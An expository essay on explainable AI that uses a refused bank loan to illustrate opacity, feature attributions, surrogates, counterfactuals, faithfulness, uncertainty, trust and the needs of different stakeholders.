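# The goal of explainable AI: making opaque models understandable without adding new uncertainty

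## What is an opaque model, and what counts as an explanation of it?

Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) try to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. A machine-learning model is a function fitted to past data. It takes the features of a case, such as a borrower's payment history, and returns an output, such as the probability that the borrower will default. Banks, hospitals and courts use these models in decisions about individuals, and often the people involved cannot follow how a model gets from the input to the output. Such a model is called opaque or, more commonly, a black box.

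*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) describes XAI as research into methods and tools that help developers, end users and others understand how a model behaves and why it produces its outputs. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) traces interest in explainability at least to the 1990s, or to the 1970s if one counts expert systems, programs that worked through hand-written rules. An expert system could explain a conclusion by listing the rules it had applied, but a neural network has no such list.

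### Why a trained model can be opaque

As Zednik explains in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), developers choose the general form of the model, the learning algorithm and the training data. The algorithm then sets the parameters, the numbers inside the function that determine what happens to any given input. Developers can usually read every parameter, but this helps them little because the parameters interact nonlinearly, so the effect of changing one depends on the values of the rest. Neural networks also often encode abstract properties of the data that do not correspond to any single parameter, and explaining the output may require knowing those properties more than the numbers.

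Complexity is only one source of opacity. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if it is proprietary. A proprietary model may be simple. *How the machine thinks* also lists technical illiteracy as a source of opacity, because people who cannot read code will not understand it even when it is public.

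Whether a model is opaque depends on the person trying to understand it. Zednik adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, on which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik reads these as the steps or states that the person could cite to explain the output. For example, suppose a bank's risk model returns the value 0.794. A back-office employee who does not know that this value signals high risk cannot decide on the loan. An engineer may know what the value signals but not which internal variables produced it.

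Sokol and Flach argue that opacity also comes in degrees, using decision trees of different sizes as an example. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions about the input. Most people can trace a path through a tree with five branches, but hardly anyone can trace one through a tree with five thousand, even though it is the same kind of model.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank has trained a neural network on the records of its past borrowers. The network uses four features: the number of late payments in the past two years, the debt-to-income ratio (the share of income that goes on debt repayments), income and postcode. It estimates the probability that an applicant will default, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.50. One applicant has four late payments, a debt-to-income ratio of 45% and an income of £30,000. Her estimated probability of default is 0.70, so the bank refuses her.

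The bank could instead have used a scorecard that adds one point for each late payment and two for a debt-to-income ratio above 40%, and refused anyone with four or more points. The applicant could then have added up her six points to see why she was refused. A scorecard like this is an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can read its decision rule directly.

Rudin wants interpretable models used for all high-stakes decisions and thinks people overrate the benefits of complexity. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool in the US justice system that predicts reoffending from more than 130 factors. A model with three if-then rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, was about equally accurate. Her argument is strongest for tabular data with meaningful features, such as a bank's. Moshkovitz and colleagues, Rudin among them, still prefer interpretable models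 where feasible, but concede that nobody knows how to build many modern models, including the large language models behind chatbots, in that form.

If the bank keeps its neural network, it needs a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour that a separate procedure produces after training. The explanation can be local, covering one prediction (why did she score 0.70?), or global, covering the whole model (how do late payments affect scores in general?). Combining local explanations does not reliably produce a global one. Bobek and Mozolewski point out that rule-based local methods may produce contradictory rules in different neighbourhoods of the data. The applicant might read in her letter that her late payments led to the refusal, while a richer applicant reads that late payments make no difference. Each rule could be right where it applies, but a customer who compared the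 two letters would still not know how the model works as a whole.

### Three explanations of the refusal

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. Suppose the average applicant scores 0.30 and our applicant scores 0.70. An attribution might divide the difference into 0.22 for her late payments, 0.12 for her debt-to-income ratio, 0.04 for her income and 0.02 for her postcode. LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods, estimate such numbers by changing the inputs and recording how the output responds. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, and 70.6% reported using feature attribution, more than any other class of method.

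A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate the opaque one, either for all inputs or only for those close to a particular input. For applicants similar to this one, it might be a single rule that refuses anyone with three or more late payments and a debt-to-income ratio above 40%. She can learn from the rule how the network treats people much like her, but not how it treats anyone else.

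A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have changed the output. If the applicant had made one late payment instead of four, and nothing else had been different, her score would have been 0.48 and the bank would have lent her the money. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this kind of explanation for automated decisions. The Oxford Internet Institute, where Wachter and Mittelstadt worked, said it appeals because the applicant learns the minimum conditions for a different decision and the bank need not describe the full logic of the algorithm.

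Finding a counterfactual is, in the simplest case, an optimisation problem. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write it in essentially this form:

x′ = arg min over x of [ λ·d(x₀, x) + (1 − λ)·d_H(x₀, x) ], subject to f(x) ≠ f(x₀)

Here x₀ is the applicant's actual record, x is an altered record and f is the decision. The term d is a distance between the two records, d_H is the share of features that differ, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between making small changes and making few of them. The search returns the smallest change that flips the decision, even if that change is moving across the road into another postcode. Sokol and colleagues report that this simple search often yields unrealistic or meaningless changes, so researchers have added further requirements, including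 plausibility (the altered record could belong to a real person) and actionability (the applicant could make the change). The counterfactual about late payments is hard to act on, because the applicant cannot undo a late payment and can only wait until it is more than two years old.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and stability

Fidelity is how often an explanation's predictions match the model's outputs. If the bank runs both the surrogate rule and the network on 1,000 applicants similar to this one, and the two agree on 930, the rule's fidelity is 93%. Whether those applicants later repaid their loans does not affect the figure, because fidelity measures agreement with the model even when the model is wrong.

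Rudin argues that a surrogate can never have perfect fidelity, because one that matched the opaque model everywhere could replace it. She also considers 90% agreement inadequate, since a tenth of the explanations are then wrong and the reader cannot be sure that any given one is right. Her argument seems right for surrogates but has much less force against counterfactuals. A counterfactual makes one claim about one altered record, and anyone who can run the model can check that claim exactly.

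Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model actually relied on. Suppose late payments cluster in a few postcodes and the network relies almost entirely on postcode. The rule about late payments would still match most of the network's decisions, so its fidelity would be high, but the applicant would wrongly conclude that paying on time will help her. *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI* (Förster, Hagn and colleagues, 2026) notes that high fidelity does not imply faithfulness in general. Rudin gives a sharper example, in which a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so an explanation based on race could reproduce the predictions fairly accurately even though the model never used race.

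Even a faithful explanation may be of little use. "Your financial record counted against you" would be true of the applicant's refusal, but she would learn nothing useful from it. Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore treat faithfulness as necessary in most cases but not sufficient.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone recomputes it or slightly alters the input. A LIME explanation is unstable if late payments rank above the debt-to-income ratio in one run but below it in a second run on the same application, or if the order flips when the applicant corrects her income from £30,000 to £30,100. Repeated runs can differ because LIME samples randomly around the input. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that sampling noise and the number of samples can reorder the most important features.

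*Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer, 2025) represents an explanation as a function e_θ(x, f), where x is the input, f the model and θ the settings of the explanation method. A change in any of the three can alter the result. Stability alone is little evidence that an explanation is faithful, because a procedure that named late payments as the cause of every refusal would be perfectly stable but faithful only by luck. Some instability is legitimate. If the network's behaviour changes sharply around an income of £30,000, a faithful explanation has to change there too.

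### Doubt about the prediction and doubt about the explanation

When a model predicts whether an applicant will default, predictive uncertainty is doubt about whether its output is right. Explanation uncertainty is doubt about whether an explanation of that output, such as that late payments drove her score, describes the model correctly.

Predictive uncertainty is aleatoric if it comes from noise in the data and epistemic if it comes from lack of knowledge. Sokol and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin. The uncertainty about the next toss is aleatoric, because people cannot reliably predict it however many tosses they record. Uncertainty about whether the coin is biased is epistemic, because it shrinks as they record more tosses. In the bank's case, suppose 10,000 past borrowers had records like the applicant's and 7,000 of them defaulted. The 0.70 is then well founded, but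 there is still a three in ten chance that she would have repaid. If the bank has lent to only ten such people, seven of whom defaulted, the true rate could easily be below 0.50.

More loan records would reduce only the epistemic uncertainty. To reduce the aleatoric uncertainty, the bank would need a new feature, perhaps job security, that separates the borrowers who repaid from those who did not. Sokol and colleagues add that a new feature often raises epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more features is harder to fit and needs more data.

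One common way to measure the two parts is to train several models for the same task and compare their outputs. For example, three models might give the applicant 0.45, 0.70 and 0.95. The average is 0.70, but one of the three would have got her the loan. Sokol and colleagues measure total uncertainty by the Shannon entropy of the average prediction, which for a yes-or-no outcome runs from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (a fair coin). The average of the three separate entropies is the aleatoric part, and the remainder is the epistemic part. Here the total is 0.88 bits, of which 0.72 are aleatoric and 0.16 epistemic. If all three models had returned 0.70, the total would still have been 0.88 bits, but all of it would have been aleatoric. However, *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds contradictions in how researchers use the two terms and proposes an alternative.

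A good estimate of predictive uncertainty does not show whether the explanation is right. An explanation can accurately describe how the network reached a score based on only ten past borrowers, or misdescribe how it reached one based on ten thousand. The first case is more dangerous for the applicant and the loan officer, because a clear list of reasons makes an unreliable score look reliable. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* warns of this false confidence and notes that methods like LIME work from the single score without accounting for the model's uncertainty. Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2026), in *Concerning Uncertainty*, find the same gap across the main families of XAI methods, which typically give reasons for a decision without indicating how reliable the decision or the reasons are.

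The two doubts are distinct, but one can add to the other. If three equally good models give the applicant different scores, late payments may also have contributed differently to each score. Chiaburu and colleagues study this by making small random changes to a model's parameters, to represent epistemic uncertainty, and to its inputs, to represent some of the aleatoric uncertainty, and then measuring how much the explanation changes. The applicant's "0.22 for late payments" could therefore be off because of errors in the data, the particular network the bank trained, or the attribution method. Förster and colleagues count the person who reads the explanation as a further source of uncertainty.

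## What does explainable AI set out to achieve?

Researchers were trying to explain models before explainable AI had a name. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces the formal research effort to a 2016 programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. The programme's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, asked for machine-learning techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Later writers mostly agree that people should understand the models, but they disagree about who has to understand what and whether more trust is a good result.

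### DARPA's programme

DARPA's programme web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, lists two aims: to make models more explainable while keeping their predictions accurate, and to enable people to understand, appropriately trust and manage the resulting systems. DARPA wanted users to learn the reasons for an output, the system's strengths and weaknesses, and how it would behave in future. A feature attribution gives the refused loan applicant only the reasons. A loan officer who read many attributions might still not know which applicants the network tends to get wrong.

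DARPA expected some conflict between explainability and accuracy, so it planned a range of methods to let developers choose a balance between the two. If Rudin is right that interpretable models are often as accurate as opaque ones, much of that conflict disappears for data like the bank's. Her view is harder to apply to images or translation, where many developers believe neural networks are significantly more accurate, as Fleisher reports in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022).

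### Problems that nobody can fully specify

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that many systems need no explanation, such as those that sort mail by postcode or help aircraft avoid collisions. In such cases, either mistakes have no serious consequences, or people have studied and tested the problem so thoroughly that they trust the system even though it is imperfect.

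"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" argues that explanation becomes necessary when developers cannot formally specify everything they want from a model. For example, a clinical system might choose treatments that control cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to them. A bank might want a fair model but be unable to define fairness fully in code. Safety is also hard to specify because nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail.

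Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's location may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and reason about it. If developers have left something out of the problem, the resulting bias is unquantified. Suppose the bank's network has learned to use postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity. The applicant's score of 0.70 could be well calibrated and have an accurate error bar. The bank would not discover the problem from either number, but it might from a large attribution to postcode. Explanations are therefore one way to reveal the effects of such gaps, which an estimate of predictive uncertainty cannot do by itself.

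*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that people ask for interpretability when the objective a model optimises does not match what matters when the model is used. One example is a model described by Caruana and colleagues (2015), which predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. These patients had died less often, but only because they had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would receive less treatment and the prediction would stop being true, a problem that testing the model's accuracy on past patients would not reveal.

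Lipton argues that "interpretability" refers to several things. He found that researchers wanted it for trust, for discovering causes, for coping with new situations, for informing decision-makers and for fairness. They also disagreed about which models were interpretable. Calling a model interpretable could mean that a person could work through the whole calculation by hand, that each parameter has a meaning, or merely that the developers have attached a post-hoc explanation. Lipton concludes that the term has "no formal technical meaning", and that some claims about interpretability therefore look more scientific than they are.

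One response, proposed in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), is to replace the search for a single definition with a separate formal specification of what each group wants to know. XAI then becomes several problems, each with its own standard for a correct explanation. The paper gives the example of work by Karimi and colleagues, who look for the smallest intervention that would change a model's output, given a causal model of how the features affect one another. The causal model matters for the refused applicant because her income affects her debt-to-income ratio. If her income rose from £30,000 to £36,000 and her repayments stayed the same, the ratio would fall from 45% to 37.5%. A method that treats the two features as independent could overstate how much she has to change.

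A specification can still be the wrong one. For example, no proof can establish that the smallest intervention is what the applicant wanted to know. *Explainable AI needs formalization* therefore recommends that people from several disciplines and professions agree on the specification.

### Understanding as the goal

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) defines explainability relative to an audience, much as Zednik treats opacity as relative to a person. An explanation that satisfies the engineer who maintains the network may make no sense to someone whose application the network assesses.

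Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that the field should aim at understanding and treat explanations as one means to it. Philosophers of science have traditionally required an explanation to be true. Páez thinks nobody can meet this requirement for the individual decisions of many opaque models, because even someone who inspects all the weights and training data cannot trace a decision to a particular causal path. Understanding may be less demanding, since scientists learn a great deal from models and idealisations that are literally false. Some philosophers hold that only the central claims behind a person's understanding have to be true, and others don't require even that.

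Fleisher also puts understanding first. He defines transparency, interpretability and explainability in terms of what stakeholders can understand. These stakeholders are the system's developers, the people who deploy it and, most importantly, the people affected by its decisions. Like Páez, he defends simplified explanations by comparing them with idealised models in science.

Understanding is a more practical goal than explanation because researchers can test for it more easily. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest giving people an explanation and a new input, then asking them to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. A loan officer who understands a network that scores applicants should be able to roughly predict how it would score the next one. Testing whether she had received an "explanation" would be much harder, since researchers do not agree on what one is.

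But relaxing the requirement of truth is risky, because people can feel that they understand something when they do not. If the bank blamed late payments for a refusal that really depended on postcode, the applicant would have a clear, satisfying and false explanation. Requiring central claims to be true rules this case out, but anyone who drops the truth requirement altogether would need another reason to reject the explanation.

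### Trust and warranted trust

In *Bridging the Gap Between Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification to Enhance Trustability*, Seuss (2021) compares DARPA's goal with that of FICO, a credit-scoring company, which asked for accurate models and trustworthy explanations that would satisfy customers' needs. He observes that both statements mention trust without examining it.

Lipton examines what it means to trust a model. If trust means confidence that a model will perform well, people should trust a sufficiently accurate model without any explanation. If it means feeling at ease, an explanation could produce trust while serving no other purpose. In a more useful sense that Lipton also considers, people trust a model when they are comfortable handing control to it. They then need to know *which* cases it gets wrong, as well as how many. If the model errs only where people err too, they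 lose nothing on average by handing over control. If it errs on cases that people find easy, human supervision may always be worth keeping.

The same explanation can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. As Afroogh and colleagues note, a detailed explanation may alert users to a system's limitations and so reduce their trust. This is a failure if the aim was to increase trust, but a success if the aim was to help people see when not to trust the system. It could also be a success under DARPA's original wording, which said users should trust the system *appropriately*. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective on the four years of research that began in 2017, omits that word in its abstract, which gives the goal as helping end users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. This may only be shorthand,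 but read literally, the shorter version would be satisfied if a loan officer trusted the network more after every explanation, however often the network was wrong.

Fleisher says that opacity makes a system less trustworthy and also makes it *seem* less trustworthy. A persuasive explanation could make the bank's network seem more trustworthy without making it any more reliable. Lipton has the same worry about a legal right to explanation, and asks how anyone could prove an explanation correct and "not merely appeasing". He suggests that a useful explanation would make falsifiable claims, and that people who disprove them should have a way to get the decision changed.

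Warranted trust is the better goal, but changes in trust are a poor measure of it. Páez points out that trusting a model involves deciding to act on its output, a decision that depends on a person's interests, resources and tolerance for risk. Two loan officers could understand the network equally well and reasonably disagree about whether to follow it. He concludes that there is "no simple correlation between explanation and trust".

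### Revealing, adding and hiding doubt

A further condition on the goal is that explanations should not add uncertainty of their own. Löfström and colleagues mention this almost in passing while listing the points at which uncertainty enters a decision, from noisy data to the explanation method. They say that robust and stable explanation methods vary less, which keeps the explanation process from adding uncertainty. They present this as a benefit of stable methods, not as a definition of XAI's goal. They also note that an explanation that reports uncertainty does not directly reduce the uncertainty in the system, though it may reduce the user's.

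An explanation can leave a person less certain and still add no new uncertainty, provided it reveals doubt that was already warranted. A doctor who learns that the pneumonia model treats asthma as protective will rightly doubt its predictions for asthmatic patients. The model has not changed, so this doubt was warranted before she saw the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim want explanations to reveal this kind of doubt.

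A loan officer might run LIME twice on the same application and get two different rankings of the features, even though the network and its score have not changed. She would then have a new question about the explanation, and answering it might tell her nothing about the applicant. Löfström and colleagues want explanation methods to be stable so that they don't add this kind of doubt.

Explanations can also hide doubt. If equally good networks disagree about the applicant and the bank explains only one network's score, the officer may become more confident in the refusal, even though the explanation doesn't show whether the networks agree. This is probably the most harmful of these effects, because a single confident-sounding explanation gives her no reason to investigate, as conflicting explanations would. She might even rate it as very helpful if asked.

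A bank could fix LIME's random seed, the number from which the software generates its samples, so that every run produces the same explanation. The sampling error would remain, but the officer would no longer see any sign of it. A requirement that explanations add no uncertainty therefore has to cover errors that stay the same from run to run, as well as visible variation.

### Is zero added uncertainty attainable?

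Explainable AI can meet the goal of adding no new uncertainty for some narrow claims. A bank's scorecard needs no separate explanation that could misdescribe it, and if the bank uses a neural network instead, it can check a counterfactual exactly by running the network on the changed input.

People can draw uncertain conclusions even from a model they can read directly. Lipton gives the example of a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. In a model of flu risk, anyone can read the weight on vaccination, but it could be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader who knows the weight can therefore still be wrong about how vaccination affects flu risk.

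Attributions and surrogates are harder, because they compress a complicated function into a few numbers or rules. Afroogh and colleagues argue that XAI faces a paradox, because an explanation that is faithful to a complex model is too complicated for most users, and one they can follow is incomplete or false. This seems too strong as a general claim, since an explanation can be incomplete without being false. "With one late payment instead of four, you would have got the loan" is easy to understand and exactly true of the network, though it leaves out nearly everything else about it. The argument does count against explanations presented as summaries of the model's reasoning, as most attributions and surrogates are.

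It is fairer to judge explanations of a model by whether they improve understanding overall than by whether they add no uncertainty. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 refusals, and 20 of the applicants would have repaid. Without explanations, she overturns 5 of those 20 refusals and none of the others, leaving 15 mistakes. With explanations, she overturns 12 of the 20, but she also relies on faulty explanations to lend to 3 people who default, so she makes 11 mistakes. She decides better with the explanations even though some of them lead her into new errors.

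To apply this test, somebody has to decide how to weigh the mistakes. If a default costs the bank five times as much as turning away a good customer, its losses in this example rise from 15 units to 23. But seven more people who deserve loans get them, and for them the change is an improvement. An average can also hide a group of applicants for whom the explanations are usually wrong. So before claiming a net gain, the bank would need to say what the explanations are for, whose mistakes count and how it will measure them.

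### What researchers and practitioners actually do

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that XAI researchers have mostly developed methods before settling what the methods are for. They support this with two surveys in their 2026 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

The first covers papers from 2023 and 2024 at ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, the main machine-learning conferences, although the detailed results also include ICLR 2025. The team searched abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability", then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a large language model, to select the papers that were mainly about explaining models, which left 617. Gemini then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed, without judging whether the claims were true.

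One literature review found that 77% of the papers it covered proposed a new method and 17% proposed a new evaluation metric, but only 11% formally defined interpretability or explainability. Just over half (56%) tested faithfulness, or whether an explanation matches the model, but only 11% ran a user study. Researchers therefore rarely check whether explanations help people understand the model.

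These figures need some caution. The team checked the language model's answers by hand for only 25 randomly chosen pairs of a paper and a question and agreed with 88% of them, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. About half of the 617 papers were presented as mainly about models that are interpretable by design, and only a quarter as mainly about post-hoc explanations of opaque models. The survey also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. When the team applied the same questions to 2025 conferences on computer vision and language processing, about 19% of the relevant papers reported user studies, and formal definitions were even rarer.

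Few papers include user studies, but according to the survey, 76% claimed to demonstrate a concrete benefit, such as finding a bug or improving a model's performance. A developer can establish such a benefit without recruiting users, but it is little evidence of whether a loan officer or an applicant would benefit.

For the second survey, Moshkovitz and colleagues asked researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Of the 43 who responded, nine had used only interpretable models, and the main results exclude them. Of the remaining 34, 70.6% worked in academia and 17.6% in industry, so the results represent researchers better than banks or hospitals. Respondents could choose several answers to each question.

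| Question | Answers from the 34 respondents |
|---|---|
| What were the explanations for? | Understanding patterns in data 58.8%; enhancing trust 58.8%; debugging and improving the model 52.9%; complying with regulations 8.8% |
| How did you check that they were correct? | Comparison with expert knowledge 44.1%; sanity checks 38.2%; a quantitative metric 35.3%; a user study 11.8%; no check, but they matched expectations 14.7%; no check, and unsure whether they were correct 8.8% |
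| How much did the method help? | Significantly 44.1%; moderately 32.4%; slightly 14.7%; not at all 2.9%; not applicable 5.9% |

More than half of the respondents wanted to enhance trust, but the answer they chose did not distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust. The most common way of checking explanations, in which an expert compares them with her own knowledge, is also weak because it tests whether an explanation is plausible rather than whether it describes the model. A doctor told that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia might well reject the explanation as a mistake, even though it correctly described a dangerous model. She would accept an explanation that cited only sensible risk factors, even if the model had ignored them.

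Over three quarters of respondents said the methods helped significantly or moderately. Yet 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same share had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. Respondents often chose a method because it was easy to implement (52.9%) or popular (47.1%), and less often because rigorous research supported it (29.4%). Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to take part. They also cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood. The reported benefits may be real, especially for debugging, where a developer can fix the supposed fault and see whether the model improves. But a respondent who was wrongly reassured by an explanation could also have answered that it helped significantly.

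Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to give priority to definitions and evaluation, though they do not call for a pause in developing methods. They respond to the possible objection that the field is too immature for foundations because many current methods are broken and should be replaced. They reply that foundations can be goals and tests for any future method, not just theorems about current ones. Others might object that developing new methods brings useful results sooner. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider this short-sighted, because clear principles could save researchers years of work on dead ends. That is plausible, but their surveys do not show it, and a developer who needs to find a bug this week has good reason to use whatever works.

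XAI may need a theory earlier than deep learning did. Deep learning succeeded before anyone could explain why, but its researchers could measure how well a network predicted, so they could tell which ideas worked. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that XAI has no equally clear sign of progress, and that more methods will probably add to the confusion. They recommend that anyone proposing a method state what it explains and to whom, make claims that an experiment could refute, and test whether the explanations help those people with a specific task.

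## Who needs explanations, and what does each group need them for?

Designers need a way to distinguish the people who might ask for an explanation. Makers of expert systems already faced this problem in the 1980s. According to *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018), developers wanted explanations for testing, and users wanted them as grounds for trust. A record of the rules the program had applied often suited neither group, because developers found it hard to interpret and users did not recognise it as the way an expert in their field would reason.

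### Ways to divide the audience

Preece and colleagues divide today's audience for explanations into four communities. Developers want to test and debug a system, and theorists want to understand how neural networks work in general. Ethicists, who include lawyers, journalists and policymakers, want assurance that a system is fair and that someone is accountable for it. Users have to decide what to do with an output, or justify what they did. The communities are defined by motive, so a criminologist who builds a prediction tool for her own research and worries about its effects on society belongs to three of them.

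The weak point of this scheme is the class of users. In Preece and colleagues' example of an insurance company, it includes the employee who operates the tool, the company's director and the clients. At a bank, this class would include both the loan officer and the rejected applicant. Preece and colleagues concede that the applicant might fit better among the ethicists, depending on how much power she thinks she has over the outcome.

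Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, distinguish users, developers, affected parties, regulators and deployers, who decide to bring a system into use. Zednik uses six roles that Tomsett and colleagues proposed in 2018, including one for people whose records the developers used as training data. The most recent of these schemes, from Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, has four groups: developers, operators, validators and subjects. The people around the bank's network would fall into these classes as follows, though some fit only loosely.

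| Person | Preece and colleagues | Roles used by Zednik | Langer and colleagues | Dhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who built the network | Developer | Creator | Developer | Developer |
| Clerk who enters the application | User | Operator | User | Operator |
| Loan officer who decides | User | Executor | User | Operator |
| Executive who chose the system | User | No clear role | Deployer | No clear group |
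| Outside auditor | Ethicist | Examiner | Regulator | Validator |
| Refused applicant | User or ethicist | Decision-subject | Affected party | Subject |
| Past borrower in the training data | Ethicist | Data-subject | No clear class | No clear group |

Zednik also gives each role a question, adapted from David Marr, a vision scientist who held that a full explanation of any information-processing system has several levels. The clerk asks *what* the system does, meaning which values she must enter and which output to pass on. If she types a date of birth in the wrong format, the score is worthless. The officer, the auditor and the applicant ask *why* the system behaves as it does. For Zednik, the answer is a pattern in the world that the network has learned, such as a link between late payments and default. The engineer asks *how* the network gets from input to output and sometimes *where*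 in the hardware a step takes place.

Most people with questions about a black box therefore do not need to look inside it. An auditor who wants to know whether the network treats foreign-born applicants as risky can begin by comparing its scores with facts about the applicants. But when two features are correlated, a pattern based on either may fit the scores, and the auditor would have to experiment on the network or inspect it to find out which feature it uses.

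### Goals and knowledge instead of job titles

Dhar and colleagues object to sorting people by profession. People with different titles often want the same thing. For example, a developer, a theorist and a data scientist may all want a better general understanding of a model. One person's goals can also change within the same job. A developer who audits a model has a validator's goals during the audit.

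The groups differ in what they know about the field, such as lending, what they know about the technology and what they are trying to do. Developers know a lot about machine learning but little about lending, while operators such as bankers are the other way round. Validators know a moderate amount about both and want to assess fairness, robustness and compliance. Subjects know little about either, and want to understand a decision, contest it or work out whether to trust it.

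Knowledge matters because two people can draw different conclusions from the same attribution. Suppose the applicant learns that her debt-to-income ratio contributed 0.12 to her score of 0.70. An engineer knows that this number is measured relative to an average applicant and includes a share of the effects of interactions between features. The applicant may conclude that paying off her debts will lower her score to 0.58. But if the ratio hardly matters for people who already have four late payments, her score might fall only to 0.68, still well above the bank's limit of 0.50.

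The scheme can still lead a designer to assume that all subjects have little knowledge, which amounts to sorting them by title again. An applicant might be an accountant, and even an applicant who knows nothing about lending is the best authority on whether the bank's record of her is correct. Dhar and colleagues recognize this danger within groups, noting that a senior cardiologist and an overworked junior doctor may differ greatly in how much time they have for an explanation and how much they trust automation. They also leave out the deployer, who often decides what everyone else gets to see.

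Different methods suit different groups, though these matches are starting points, not prescriptions. Attributions and surrogates suit developers and validators, and counterfactuals suit validators, operators and subjects. Circuit tracing, which follows a computation through the internal parts of a network, suits developers. The time a method takes also matters, because LIME and similar methods often have to query the model hundreds of times for one explanation. An auditor can wait for that, but a loan officer with a customer at her desk may not be able to.

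### How an explanation is supposed to help

A good classification does not show whether an explanation helped anyone. Langer and colleagues address this with a model of the steps between giving an explanation and meeting people's needs. They use the term "desiderata" for people's interests, expectations and demands regarding a system. From more than 100 publications, they collected 29 desiderata that researchers had linked to XAI, including debugging, fairness, informed consent and acceptance. Most of the publications claimed that explanations would help satisfy these desiderata but did not test the claim.

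In Langer and colleagues' model, an explanation method produces information, the information helps a person understand the system, and her understanding affects whether her desiderata are satisfied. Context influences both how much she understands and how far that understanding satisfies her desiderata. For example, a loan officer in a hurry will learn less from a chart than one with time to study it. Langer and colleagues also cite Kizilcec, who found that explanations changed how fair people thought an outcome was only when the outcome violated their expectations.

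The model helps identify where an explanation failed. Suppose the applicant receives a letter and still cannot contest her refusal. The method may have produced false information, or the information may have been true but too technical for her. Or she may have understood it and found that the bank has no appeals process. A better attribution method would help only in the first case.

Langer and colleagues also distinguish two ways of satisfying a desideratum. Fairness, for example, is satisfied *substantially* if the system is fair, and *epistemically* if the person who wants fairness can tell whether, and to what extent, the system is fair. Explanations can contribute to the epistemic side of every desideratum, but they often don't directly contribute to the substantial side. If an auditor discovers that the network penalises certain postcodes, the network remains unfair until somebody changes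 it. For some desiderata, understanding the system also contributes directly to the substantial side. A loan officer who wants to keep her independence gains some of it by understanding the score, because she can then disagree with it for a reason.

The claim that explanations always satisfy people by helping them understand seems too strong. Deployers want people to accept their systems, and a soothing but false letter might achieve that without helping the applicant understand anything. The model would work better as a standard for how explanations *ought* to satisfy people. Langer and colleagues partly allow for this by saying that some desiderata may not be justifiable and that ethics and law have to settle which ones are.

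### Four people and one refusal

**The engineer** wants to know what to fix. Suppose the network gives people who have recently moved house an average score of 0.40, but only 20% of them default. She will learn little about this from one attribution. She needs attributions for a few hundred such people to compare with those for people who have not moved, and access to the network's internals in case the comparison shows something unexpected. If postcode dominates, she can check whether the bank has been recording old addresses. A wrong diagnosis would harm her most, because she could spend weeks correcting data that was fine. But she would probably find out, because she can retrain the network and measure whether the problem has gone. She can accept explanations that are often wrong as long as they are easy to test.

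**The loan officer** wants to know whether to follow the score in this case. Seeing which facts the network used helps her compare them with what else she knows about the applicant. If all four late payments fell during a long hospital stay, for example, the network has no feature that could record this. She also needs to know how reliable the network's scores are for similar applicants. The worst error is an explanation that makes a wrongly low score look well founded, because she will then refuse someone who would have repaid. She will seldom learn of the mistake, because the bank finds out which borrowers default but not whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

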